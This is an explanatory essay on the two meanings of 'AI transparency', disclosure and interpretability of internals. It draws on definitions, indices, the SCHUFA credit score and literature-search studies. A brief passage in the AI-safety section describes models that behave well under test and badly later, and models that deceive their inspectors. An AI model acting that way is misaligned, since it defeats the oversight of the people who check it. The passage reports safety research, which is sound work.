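# Documentation and disclosure as a separate meaning of AI transparency

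## Two things people call AI transparency

In writing about artificial intelligence, "transparency" has two main meanings. It can mean that a developer shares information about an AI system, its training data, its tests or the company itself. It can also mean that people can see and understand the computation that turns the system's input into an output. These can be called *transparency as disclosure* and *transparency of internals*. Either can exist without the other, as when a company publishes two hundred pages about a system whose computation nobody can follow, or a bank decides on loans with a short, simple formula that it keeps secret.

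Some specialists distinguish the two meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, has separate glossary entries for "algorithmic" and "institutional" transparency. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 400 users, builders and policymakers about what they want from transparency, blurs the distinction in its background section by listing model cards and system cards among "explainability tools". These are documents that a company writes about its product, and although they may be useful, they do not explain why a model gave a particular answer.

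### What is inside a trained model

A model is a computer program that processes inputs to perform a task, such as predicting a loan default or writing a paragraph. In ordinary software, programmers write the rules. The developers of a neural network, the type of model behind today's chatbots, write only a general structure and use a training procedure to find the rest. The structure consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by another number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes a transformed version of the sum to the next layer. The weights and a few other learned numbers are the model's parameters. The training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights. It measures the error in the network's output and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over billions or trillions of examples.

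OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion, according to *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026). Reading Kimi K2's parameters at one per second would take almost 32,000 years.

A long list of parameters is hard to understand mainly because the individual numbers have no clear meaning on their own. In a hand-made credit formula, each weight applies to a named fact, such as the age of the applicant's bank account, so a reader can learn something from its size. A unit in the middle of a neural network receives its inputs from other units, and no one chose what those units should stand for. The effect of one weight also depends on thousands of others. Someone could work through the whole calculation on paper without a mistake and learn what the model answered, but not, in any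 useful sense, why. As Hohensinner and colleagues point out, the parameters also do not link back to the training data by default, so a reader cannot look up which texts lie behind a given answer.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs by examining its internal workings. Researchers typically run the model on chosen inputs, record which internal patterns become active, and look for patterns that match something a person can name. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In May 2024, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* called the available techniques for explaining any given output "severely limited". That judgment is now two and a half years old, and Hohensinner and colleagues cite later work that traces circuits inside language models. But partly tracing some circuits falls far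 short of fully explaining a model. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that people reason about many deep-learning systems only from their inputs and outputs, which is what "black box" means.

Explainability, a looser idea, means giving people reasons for a system's output, whether or not anyone found those reasons by examining the system's internals. If a letter tells an applicant "you asked for three loans last year", that reason might describe what drove the calculation, or it might be a plausible summary that a different program produced afterwards. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* discusses a ruling in which the European Court of Justice required clear explanations of automated credit assessments but rejected a right to the "complex mathematical formula" because consumers could not follow it.

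### Who discloses what, and to whom

Disclosure happens between people, and it depends on who receives it. *Modeling Disclosive Transparency in NLP Application Descriptions* (Saxon, Levy and colleagues, 2021) covers what a system's producers tell buyers, users and the general public. Users mostly want to know whether they can rely on an answer. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's model takes on part of the risk and wants to see test results and known limits. Outside researchers need enough detail to repeat a test. Regulators check whether a company follows the rules, and may see material that the public never does. Journalists and campaigners want to hold the company to account for how it gets its data or how much energy it uses.

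No single publication serves all of these people well. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers said current transparency practices reflect their needs very well, compared with 28% of ordinary users. The team recruited participants partly through an online panel and partly through acquaintances, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain, but the gap is large.

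Companies can disclose many kinds of information about their AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers of foundation models (large models that others adapt to many uses) on 100 items, including data sources, computing power, risk tests, numbers of users, whistleblower protection and the organisation chart of the teams involved. Much of this matters for public accountability, but very little of it would help anyone follow how the model gets from a question to an answer.

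Much of the information appears in three kinds of document. A model card is a short, structured document on a trained model's intended use, data, test results and limits. A datasheet describes a dataset's creation, contents and recommended uses. A system card is a developer's report on a deployed AI system (the model and the software around it), including its safety tests and safeguards. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build systems out of several language models, distinguishes such documentation from algorithmic explanations.

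### Four systems compared

The examples below are deliberately simple. The right-hand column concerns the computation itself, and whether anyone with full access to it can follow it.

| System | What is disclosed | What is understood |
|---|---|---|
| A simple credit-scoring formula that the lender keeps secret | Nothing, or at most a list of the factors | Everything, but only by the lender's own staff |
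| A large language model with a long public report | Intended uses, test results, known limits, safeguards | Fragments, even by the developer |
| An open-weight model with no documentation | The parameters and the means to run them; nothing about data, tests or intended use | Very little, until researchers study the internals |
| A small published decision tree | Every question, branch and outcome | Everything, by anyone who reads it |

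A real case in Germany resembles both of the simple systems. SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people by its own count, and for years it kept its scoring formula secret. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice upheld this secrecy. According to the law firm Hunton, people had a right to learn which factors the bureau considered, but not how the formula weighed them. Kreditwesen, a German banking publication, gives the usual defence that competitors could copy a published formula and fraudsters could game it. The legal scholar Jürgen Taeger also thought the formula had to remain a trade secret, as he told the University of Oldenburg in an interview.

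The secrecy had little to do with difficulty, at least for part of what the bureau does. SCHUFA names two methods. One is logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here each x is a fact, each w is its weight and b is a constant. A statistician who has the weights can see how much each fact counts. The other method, gradient tree boosting, adds together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and the result is much harder to understand. So the "simple secret formula" describes only some of SCHUFA's scores. The bureau also states that it disclosed its procedures to the data protection regulator, so the formula was not secret from everyone.

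In March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a new score and published the calculation. It is a points table rather than a tree, but a person can work through it by hand. mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists the twelve criteria, including having no payment defaults (up to 264 points), an old bank account (up to 69), a mortgage (55), and a completed identity check (38). The maximum values add up to 999, the top of the scale. Someone with full marks on everything except the mortgage gets 944.

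In practice, businesses may use more than the table shows. They have until the end of 2028 to switch from the older scores. Only about a quarter of those that used SCHUFA's industry scores had adopted the new one around its launch, according to *Neuer Schufa Score*, an article from a German advice site. Companies can also request additional credit data from SCHUFA, which led to new accusations of opacity that SCHUFA rejects, as Rhein-Zeitung reported in *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026).

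Some people could not make sense of their new score either. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), collects complaints from March to May 2026. One man had more than €300,000 in liquid assets, no debts, and a score of 695, which counts only as "acceptable". The published table accounts for this, since none of its twelve criteria concerns savings, but it does not explain why a credit score should ignore them. The federation selected striking cases, so its report does not show how common such complaints are. It does suggest that a person can have the complete formula and still lack the explanation he wanted.

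### Why downloadable weights are a separate matter

The open-weight model causes the most confusion of the four because it looks like the extreme case of openness. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) adds that the release should include the architecture and enough code to run the model. This form of access is valuable because people can run the model on their own machines, adapt it, and examine its internals in ways that a company's website does not allow. The paper also argues that the information companies supply about closed models generally does not make up for the missing access.

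But a download need not come with documentation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) credits open weights with allowing deeper inspection and then warns that they do not guarantee greater transparency from the developer. The scores bear this out. Wan and colleagues use "openness" for public access to at least the weights and "transparency" for public access to information, and they find that the two often part ways. IBM and AI21 Labs, both of which release the weights of their flagship models, averaged 81 points out of 100. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30. Writer, which kept its weights closed, scored 72. (Smith and colleagues, as it happens, call this the "Openness Index", which is exactly the mix-up its makers try to prevent.)

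Downloading a model gives researchers the material for interpretability work, but they still have to do that work to understand the model. Documentation would often help. Hohensinner and colleagues argue that researchers need both the parameters and their sources to find out where a piece of knowledge sits in the parameters and which data put it there. Disclosure can therefore support the study of a model's internals, and a developer can publish what that study finds, but neither happens automatically.

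### Where the mixture may do harm

The two meanings of "AI transparency" can cause confusion in a literature search, for example. A student who searches a database for the term, hoping to find studies of what companies publish, may get papers on explaining neural networks instead, or the reverse. The student may then wrongly conclude that there is a gap in the research.

Policy debates can also confuse the two meanings of transparency. A legislator who worries that models are black boxes might vote for a reporting duty, which would not make the models' inner workings any easier to understand. An opponent might reject the same duty because nobody can fully explain a neural network, even though the bill would require the company to report only test results it already has.

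The third is the way people talk about progress in safety. When a developer publishes a longer system card than last year's, the public may well know more about the company's tests, but the added length does not show whether anyone can understand or control the model better.

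## How researchers and official guidelines define transparency

Transparency causes confusion partly because people define it differently. Many computer scientists treat it as a property of a model, like size or accuracy, while the organisations that write guidelines usually treat it as something people provide to one another. Several scholars have tried to clarify these uses, and one group argues that there is only one kind of transparency.

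### A property of the model

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives a widely copied technical definition of transparency. Researchers at the time often called their models interpretable without explaining what they meant. Lipton read the literature and concluded that they had no clear definition, not even an unwritten one they all agreed on.

Lipton then split the subject according to what a person wants to know. Transparency concerns how the model works, while post-hoc explanations cover what else people can learn from a finished model, for instance by looking up similar cases. Transparency in this sense is the opposite of being a black box, and it has three levels.

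The strictest level is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This favours small models. A full decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints, so a person could follow one loan applicant's path but couldn't keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to produce a single answer. No type of model is interpretable by nature, since a formula with a huge number of terms may be harder to grasp than a compact neural network.

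*Decomposability* requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. In a medical decision tree, for example, one branch might hold all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, even if it is short. Even clearly labeled weights can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If frail people get vaccinated more often, vaccination can look harmful in a model that leaves frailty out.

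*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on data that nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks came with no such guarantee when Lipton wrote, and researchers did not understand why their training worked so well. (Human brains, Lipton adds, fail at all three levels.)

None of these levels depends on publication. The simple credit formula described earlier could pass at every level even though it is secret, and the language model would fail at all of them despite its long public report.

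Later researchers kept the three names but applied "algorithmic transparency" to the finished model instead of the training procedure. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as understanding the procedure a model follows to produce its output, and gives the example of a method that finds the most similar known case and copies its label. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise requires the mathematical process from input to output to be open to scrutiny.

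*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the levels of transparency as nested, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definition, that is not always true. A neural network with three units is small enough to calculate by hand, but training it may produce different weights on different runs. Taken literally, the 2026 wording might cover even an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, because anyone can inspect each step of its arithmetic.

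People who write about governance use "algorithmic transparency" even more loosely. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) describes a report on the subject that lists seven things to address, only one of which is the algorithm. The others are data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage.

### "Transparency tools" in AI safety

Researchers who worry about advanced AI had a practical reason to adopt the technical meaning of transparency. A model might behave well in every test and badly afterwards, so they wanted a way to check it besides watching its behavior. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares plans for training such systems, and three of the eleven have "transparency tools" in their names.

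One of these plans begins by training a model in an environment that rewards honesty, cooperation and acceptance of correction. Before deployment, people use transparency tools to check the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. If they find a problem, they can throw the model away and start again. Hubinger thinks this could plausibly catch a model that has learned a rough substitute for the intended goal, but probably not one that is actively trying to trick the inspectors. To prevent that kind of deception from arising, developers would likely have to build the checks into training.

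In another plan, an overseer repeatedly inspects the model during training. Hubinger points out that whether the model is "transparent enough" then depends on the overseer's tools. So even here transparency is partly relative to an observer, but the observer has full access to the model. A company that publishes nothing could still carry out this inspection.

Critch and Krueger (2020) use the word in a similar way in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. "Transparency and explainability" is one of the 29 research directions the report covers that might help prevent human extinction. Transparency means inspecting the inner workings of a system, and explainability means showing how its decisions depend on the circumstances. Critch and Krueger note that the two together are sometimes called "interpretability".

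Critch and Krueger draw their analogy from business disclosure. Businesses have to keep records so that tax authorities and other agencies can check on them, which makes it harder to spend money on illegal activities. Critch and Krueger imagine similar record-keeping inside an AI system, so that people could notice undesirable patterns of thought before they lead to harmful actions. The AI system takes the place of the business in this analogy, so the records would describe the system's reasoning and give the public no information about the company that built it.

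They also see two dangers. Developers who train a system to give convincing explanations are in effect training it to deceive people whenever it makes a mistake. And good inspection tools might help engineers build more complex systems, including some that the tools can't handle.

By 2022 the vocabulary was changing. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) uses "transparent" in its title, but the term it defines is "interpretability method", meaning any process that describes an AI system's computations in terms people can understand. It reviews more than 300 works and covers the "inner" methods, which study a network's weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations.

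AI safety researchers now mostly say "interpretability" instead of "transparency", or "mechanistic interpretability" when they try to work out in detail how the parts of a network produce its behaviour. A safety researcher who asked for better transparency tools in 2020 was asking for what people now call interpretability research, which has little to do with model cards.

### Definitions based on disclosure

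The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in 2023. Under the framework, an AI system is transparent to the degree that people who interact with it can get information about the system and what it produces, even if they don't realise they are dealing with one.

NIST distinguishes transparency from explainability and interpretability. Roughly, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did and what the result means for the user. NIST uses "explainability" to refer to the mechanisms underlying the system's operation. This is close to what AI safety researchers call interpretability, so more than one term changes meaning between the two literatures.

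The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the heading "transparency and explainability", it asks those who develop and run AI systems to commit to transparency and "responsible disclosure". They should help people understand in general what AI systems can and cannot do, tell people when they are dealing with one, and give people harmed by a system enough information to challenge its output. Where feasible and useful, they should also explain in plain language which data, factors or logic led to a result. This comes close to requesting an account of the computation, but the purpose is still to inform people, and the condition allows for systems that nobody can explain.

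The European Commission's expert group on AI made transparency one of seven requirements for trustworthy AI in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The requirement covers data, systems and business models. It includes ways to trace what a system did, explanations that suit the audience, and telling people when they are dealing with AI. Andrada, Clowes and Smart, in *Varieties of Transparency*, object that the group never defines transparency, so it is hard to tell how helpful the requirement is. Larsson and Heintz cite a count of the principles in 84 ethics guidelines, which found that transparency was the most common.

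Saxon and colleagues call the disclosure meaning "disclosive transparency" and describe it as communicating truthfully and clearly about what an AI system does. They distinguish it from explainability and from the use of "transparent" to mean that users do not notice a system.

They then tried to measure it, using short descriptions of language-processing systems. One part of their measure is replicability, or how much of what someone would need to rebuild the system is in the description. As a stand-in, they trained a language model to expand the abstract of a research paper into the full text and checked how much of the real paper's information reappeared. (They also tried a second method, which compares the sentences of the abstract and the paper directly.) The other part is whether ordinary readers could follow the style. For this they compared how likely the text is according to a model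 of general web writing and according to a model of academic writing:

C = log P(text | general) − log P(text | academic)

A higher C means plainer language. The team tested the scores against four doctoral students' ratings of 55 abstracts about systems for the general public. The style score correlated at 0.37 with ratings of how well an abstract explained the system's task, and the replicability score correlated at 0.31 with ratings of how well it explained the components. Both correlations are modest and leave most of the variation unexplained.

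The scores also depend entirely on the texts, so an imaginary system with a clear, detailed description could score well, even though truth is half of the definition. Measures of disclosure generally have this problem, because it is much easier to check whether a document contains certain information than whether that information is correct.

By 2023, the disclosure meaning had spread widely. In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023), Mei, Saxon and colleagues, including Lipton, argue that "transparency" is too overloaded to express a precise policy aim, and that people who use the term often talk past each other. They list seven definitions from different fields, including public policy, data collection and fairness. Six describe transparency as disclosing something. The seventh, from interpretability research, refers to explanations that help people understand how a system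 functions.

### Attempts to sort the meanings

Mei and colleagues divide transparency by the source of the information. In "human disclosure", people provide information about a system, such as who is represented in its training data. In "system disclosure", the system itself provides the information, for example when a chatbot gives reasons for its answer. The distinction is useful because the two can fail in different ways. A company can lie or leave things out, while a system can produce a fluent reason that did not influence its decision.

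Larsson and Heintz regard explainability research as a narrow, "model-close" part of a much larger subject. They list six other things that affect how transparent AI is in practice and that could remain unchanged even if the technical problem were completely solved: trade secrets, the risk that people will game an open system, how much users know about data and algorithms, the words and metaphors that companies use, the complex trade in personal data, and personalised results that make discrimination hard for regulators to detect.

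Larsson and Heintz also offer a reason why people like the word so much. A transparent material lets light through, and English speakers commonly talk about knowing as if it were seeing. Transparency therefore sounds good, and a black box sounds bad, even before anyone has specified what would be revealed. This can be convenient for companies. They cite a study of American data brokers, firms that trade in personal information, which argues that transparency can deflect regulation and create only the illusion of reform.

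In *Three Levels of AI Transparency* (2023), Haresamudram, Larsson and Heintz distinguish three levels of transparency, which broadly concern the model (algorithmic), the contact between the system and its users (interaction), and the institutions and society around the system (social). They argue that research has often covered only the algorithmic level and that trust in AI depends on all three.

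Andrada and colleagues start from a different contrast, between seeing into a technology and seeing through it. A driver who is used to a navigation app can think about the road and barely notice the app. Philosophers of technology call the app transparent in this case, and Andrada and colleagues name this "transparency-in-use". Computer scientists similarly call a process transparent when the user does not see it. Transparency therefore has a third meaning, in which something is invisible rather than visible. This rarely causes confusion in debates about AI companies, since hardly anyone who calls for more transparency wants AI to be harder to notice.

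Andrada and colleagues call seeing into a technology "reflective transparency" and divide it into three kinds. Material transparency concerns the energy, labour and hardware behind a system. Transformational transparency concerns what the system does to its users, such as how constant GPS use affects people's ability to find their way. Information transparency involves disclosing facts about a system, such as its algorithms and training data, but Andrada and colleagues also include the meaning of a neural network's weights in this category. Their typology therefore groups facts that a company has not published about its data with facts about the weights that nobody knows.

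Mittelstadt's book chapter *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* separates the two terms most clearly. It uses "interpretability" for questions about how a model functions and how it produced a particular output, and "transparency" for questions about how people designed and tested the system and who governs it. Transparency in this sense does not cover how the system functions. The chapter accordingly distinguishes methods for explaining models from "transparency frameworks", which are methods for providing information about datasets, models and their uses.

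This is nearly the reverse of Lipton's usage. Mittelstadt cites Lipton's three levels as forms of interpretability and warns that the chapter's conventions may contradict other work. The scheme is clear, and anyone who adopts it will avoid much confusion, but it can't change what other people meant by "transparency".

Two of the systems compared earlier show how much the definitions differ. The verdicts in the last two columns come from applying each definition to these systems, which the sources do not discuss.

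| Source | What "transparency" requires | A simple but secret credit formula | A language model with a long public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A person can understand how the model works | Transparent | Opaque |
| NIST | Information about the system is available to those who interact with it | Opaque | Transparent to a large extent |
| Mittelstadt | Information about design, testing and governance | Opaque | Transparent, as far as the report goes |
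| Andrada and colleagues (reflective transparency) | People can see into the system, its material basis or its effects | Transparent to the lender's staff only | Partly transparent |

### Is there really only one kind?

Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, think a single definition can cover all of this. In their view, something is transparent to a particular audience, for a particular purpose, when relevant and understandable information about it is available and accessible to that audience and sufficient for that purpose. They call this moral transparency when the purpose is to judge whether the thing respects certain values, such as fairness.

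Information is available if it exists, and accessible if the audience can get it. If the owner of a tool for predicting reoffending refuses to tell a campaign group how it works, the information is available but not accessible to the group. A fact in a footnote that search engines do not find is barely accessible. Information must also be understandable to the people who receive it and relevant to their question. A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal may need only the main reason for it. The complete program code would probably be useless to the applicant, although an expert might need it.

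One advantage of this definition is that Hayes and colleagues can explain why publishing is neither sufficient nor always necessary for transparency. An organisation may release its files and still leave the public confused. It may also keep them secret until an employee leaks them, and the public then learns something although the organisation was never open. The definition also applies equally well to a model, a company or a government office.

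Specifying the audience can even resolve an apparent contradiction in the table. The secret credit formula seems both transparent and not transparent because it is transparent to the lender's staff and opaque to applicants. Such a contradiction is usually a sign that a word has two meanings, but a town can be near one place and far from another without "near" having two meanings.

The language model with the long report is a harder case because the audience and purpose can stay the same while X, the thing being made transparent, differs. An outside researcher who wants to know whether the model is safe may have plenty of information about the developer's tests and almost none about the model's computation. The two meanings of transparency therefore remain as different choices of X, with disclosure covering the company's testing and transparency of internals covering the computation.

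A defender of the single definition could accept this and still object to counting two meanings. Transparency could just as well be about the training data, the energy use, the organisation chart or the program code. "Knowledge" does not have dozens of meanings just because people know about dozens of subjects, and the defender could argue that the same is true of transparency.

The best reason to treat disclosure as a separate meaning of transparency is that it faces different obstacles from explanation, a point supported by Hayes and colleagues' own list of three sources of opacity. People may keep an algorithm secret, they may lack the skill to understand it, or it may be too complex for even experts to understand. A company can choose to end its secrecy, or a law can force it to. Education or a clearer text can help with a lack of skill. But a company cannot disclose an explanation of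 its model that nobody has, even if a law requires it. Someone must first discover the explanation or build a simpler model. In Hayes and colleagues' terms, a secret test result is not accessible, while an explanation that nobody has found is not available.

Hayes and colleagues rely on this difference when they discuss deep learning. They write that the internal processes of such systems may never become completely transparent, but people may still learn enough to judge whether a system is acceptable. Explanations of the internals are necessary only so far as they help with that judgment, although Hayes and colleagues add that this counts against using opaque systems where the risks are high. Tests and records may not be enough for the most capable models, especially given Hubinger's worry about models that deceive their inspectors. But the argument makes sense only if one separates a system's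 internals from everything else one could know about it. The paper's title, with its "of and concerning", makes much the same distinction.

Hayes and colleagues are probably right that there is one general concept, but it is still useful to speak of two meanings. People who call for "transparent AI" rarely specify X, A or P, so their readers fill in the gaps from the field they know best. Asking "transparency of what?" would clear up most of the resulting misunderstandings, and asking "for whom?" would clear up many of the rest.

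Disclosure and interpretability overlap somewhat, since published interpretability findings belong to both. Mei and colleagues also point out that even experts often do not know how a black-box system gets from input to output, and may need interpretability methods before they can describe the system honestly. For example, a company may sincerely report that its model does not use an applicant's ethnicity, and be wrong because the model has learned to infer it from other facts.

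## What literature searches for "transparency" find and miss

Most databases of research papers match words rather than meanings, so how much a search for "transparency" mixes its two meanings depends on how researchers use the word. Several teams have counted its uses, and a few have also read some of the papers.

### What highly cited papers mean by it

The largest count comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*, wanted to know whether policymakers and AI researchers mean the same things by the same words. (The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who doubts that another character knows what "inconceivable" means.)

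The study started with a combined collection of papers from six databases. A classifier trained to recognise AI research picked out 2,324,124 papers from 2010 to 2021. The team then searched their titles and abstracts for 13 keywords, including transparency, explainability, interpretability, safety and bias. Twelve came from NIST's framework, and the team added "trust". It left out NIST's terms "valid" and "accurate" because almost any AI paper might use them. The search returned 322,209 papers, or 14% of the AI papers.

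Because a paper's subject is hard to judge from a keyword, the team also read the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. Most of the "transparency" papers fitted NIST's definition, which is that people who interact with a system can get information about it. But more than two-thirds also mentioned another trustworthiness term, especially explainability or interpretability. Several discussed the merits of explanations produced after the fact, or of "transparent algorithms". Others addressed whether transparency leads people to trust or adopt AI, and several proposed ways to make a particular application or dataset more transparent.

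Two-thirds is high compared with the full set of 322,209 papers, of which only 12% mentioned more than one of the 13 terms. The comparison is rough, since the 50 papers are all from one year and unusually well cited, but it suggests that "transparency" rarely appears alone. Probasco and colleagues connect many of these papers with explainable AI, a research area that tries to build systems whose decisions users can understand and trust.

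The good fit with NIST's definition is weaker evidence than it seems, because the definition is broad enough that information about the system covers explanations of a model's output. A paper on explaining image classifiers could therefore fit it as well as one on model cards. A searcher would most want to know how many of the 50 papers were mainly about disclosure and how many were mainly about explanation, but Probasco and colleagues do not report this.

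Some other keywords are more ambiguous than "transparency", but their mismatches are easy to spot. About half of the "safety" papers concerned using AI to make something else safer, such as construction or medicine, and "security" had a similar problem. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" abstracts used the word in a technical sense, as in "weights and biases", rather than to mean discrimination. Someone who wants studies of racial bias will quickly discard a paper about weights and biases, but someone who wants studies of disclosure may keep a paper on explaining models, because researchers also describe that work as making AI more transparent.

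The terms that appear alongside "transparency" also vary with the source. Probasco and colleagues looked at calls for papers from 11 major AI conferences. None mentioned transparency in 2019, but five did in 2023, usually grouping it with fairness and accountability. The 2023 call for CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, grouped it with fairness, accountability, privacy and ethics, and listed explainable computer vision separately.

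*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025) found a similar pattern at AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. It applied topic modelling, in which a program groups texts by words that tend to occur together, to 235 articles. The topics on transparency, fairness and ethics lay close together and farther from the topic on explanations. A search for "transparency" in these proceedings will therefore probably return more about accountability, and less about explaining models, than the same search in a general database.

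### Do governments and researchers disagree?

In the follow-up *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared the same research papers with ten policy documents from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. They manually marked every passage about trustworthy AI in the policy documents. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

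The team found that governments and researchers broadly agreed on definitions, and thought the two communities could resolve the slight differences that remained. This is good evidence against the strong claim that policymakers and scientists mean entirely different things by these words.

Transparency was a standard principle in the policy documents, but it was among the five rarest keywords in research titles and abstracts. The contrast was even greater for accountability, one of the most frequent terms in the policy documents. Only 276 research papers from 2021 mentioned it, while 14,812 mentioned reliability.

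However, the policy documents and the research can agree with each other even if neither keeps the meanings apart. Toney-Wails and colleagues say that not all five countries distinguish clearly between transparency and explainability, and that this can be confusing. All five want people to know when they are dealing with a system that uses AI to make decisions, which is a form of disclosure. But the documents also use "transparency" for the ability to observe how a system works. Researchers who use both terms in an abstract may blend them similarly. Someone who moves from the policy documents to the research may therefore find the terms familiar but still not know what a particular paper covers.

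The choice of countries probably helped too, because the team selected close allies of the United States and all five adhere to the OECD's AI principles. The 650 papers date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so the study can't show whether the word's use in research has changed since then.

### Ethics guidelines and newer counts

The count of 84 ethics guidelines that Larsson and Heintz cite comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). Companies and public bodies wrote most of the documents. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, and justice and fairness came second with 68.

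But "transparency" in this count is a heading for eight codes, the labels that the team attached to passages. One is transparency itself, four concern understanding (explainability, explicability, understandability and interpretability), and three concern telling people things (communication, disclosure and "showing"). A guideline that asked only for explainable models would count toward the 73, and so would one that asked only for a list of data sources.

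Jobin and colleagues do not give separate totals for the codes. They report that many documents called for developers and users of AI to disclose more, but varied greatly in what should be disclosed, including source code, data use, known limitations and even investments in AI. Among the proposed remedies, audits were supported mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

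Pooling the codes was reasonable for a survey of this kind. The justice and fairness heading covers even more codes, and Jobin and colleagues warn that the apparent consensus hides large differences. But it is misleading to cite "73 of 84" as proof that the world wants model cards or interpretability research.

Later studies still combine the terms. In *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025) cite an analysis of 200 AI ethics documents that treats transparency, explainability and auditability as a single principle. They started with 2,006 papers on trust or ethics in language models and generative AI, then read 68 whose abstracts mentioned trust. These contained 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness, and the most common elements were transparency, explainability and reliability. The search terms did not include "transparency",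 so the study also shows that some relevant discussion appears under "trust".

### Two reviews with no sources in common

Two literature reviews from 2024 show how far apart research on explanation and research on documentation can be. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, cover six requirements for trustworthy AI, one of which is "transparency and explainability". They call transparency and explainability related but distinct. They focus on explainability as a way to achieve transparency because, they say, there is no consensus on what transparency means.

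The rest of that part describes methods for explaining a model's outputs, such as estimating how much each input contributed, and for testing whether the explanations are accurate or useful. It draws on 47 of the review's 183 publications, more than the part on any other requirement. Documentation comes up mainly under accountability, in short remarks on what companies should record and on the duties in the EU's AI Act.

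Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024) also begin with AI's problems of transparency and accountability in *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, but they review only documentation, not methods for explaining a model's outputs. They searched for studies that contribute a checklist for describing data, models or whole systems, and selected 39.

Both teams searched Scopus, a large database of abstracts and citations, so the choice of database can't explain the difference. Their reference lists have no works in common, though some of the same people appear in both. Gebru and Mitchell, who led the original papers on datasheets and model cards, are also in Kowald and colleagues' list, but for work on face analysis and on fairness.

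Some of this separation follows from the teams' aims. Arnold and colleagues wanted checklists, while Kowald and colleagues had five other requirements to cover and left out highly specialised articles. Two reviews are also too few to show how often this happens. But a student looking for an overview of AI transparency might easily find either one. Arnold and colleagues' title makes the scope clear, but readers of Kowald and colleagues won't learn that the review mostly leaves out documentation until they reach its definition of transparency.

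### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a search works:

precision = relevant papers found / all papers found

recall = relevant papers found / all relevant papers that exist

A search with low precision returns many irrelevant results, and one with low recall misses many relevant papers. Broader search terms usually raise recall and lower precision.

Suppose someone wants papers on interpretability, and the database contains 1,000 of them, including 50 older papers on AI safety. These figures are invented.

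| Search | Papers found | Relevant papers found | Precision | Recall | Older safety papers found (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "transparency" | 400 | 120 | 30% | 12% | 40 |
| "interpretability" | 900 | 720 | 80% | 72% | 10 |
| either word | 1,220 | 770 | 63% | 77% | 45 |
| "interpretability", or "transparency" together with "AI safety" | 960 | 755 | 79% | 76% | 45 |

The search for "transparency" returns mostly results about other subjects, such as company reporting or open government, and misses 88% of the interpretability papers.

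The search for "interpretability" looks much better, with 72% recall overall, but it finds only 10 of the 50 older safety papers (20%). The other 40 use the term "transparency tools", as Hubinger did in 2020, and never use the newer word in a title or abstract. A searcher who saw only the 900 results might conclude that early safety researchers took little interest in the internals of models.

Searching for either word finds most of these papers, but it returns 320 more results to get 50 more relevant ones. The last search counts "transparency" as a match only if "AI safety" also appears. It finds just as many of the older safety papers and adds only 60 results to the original 900.

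In this example, and probably in many real searches, low recall does more damage than low precision because the searcher can't tell from the results that a relevant paper is missing. Irrelevant papers waste time, but the searcher can at least see them.
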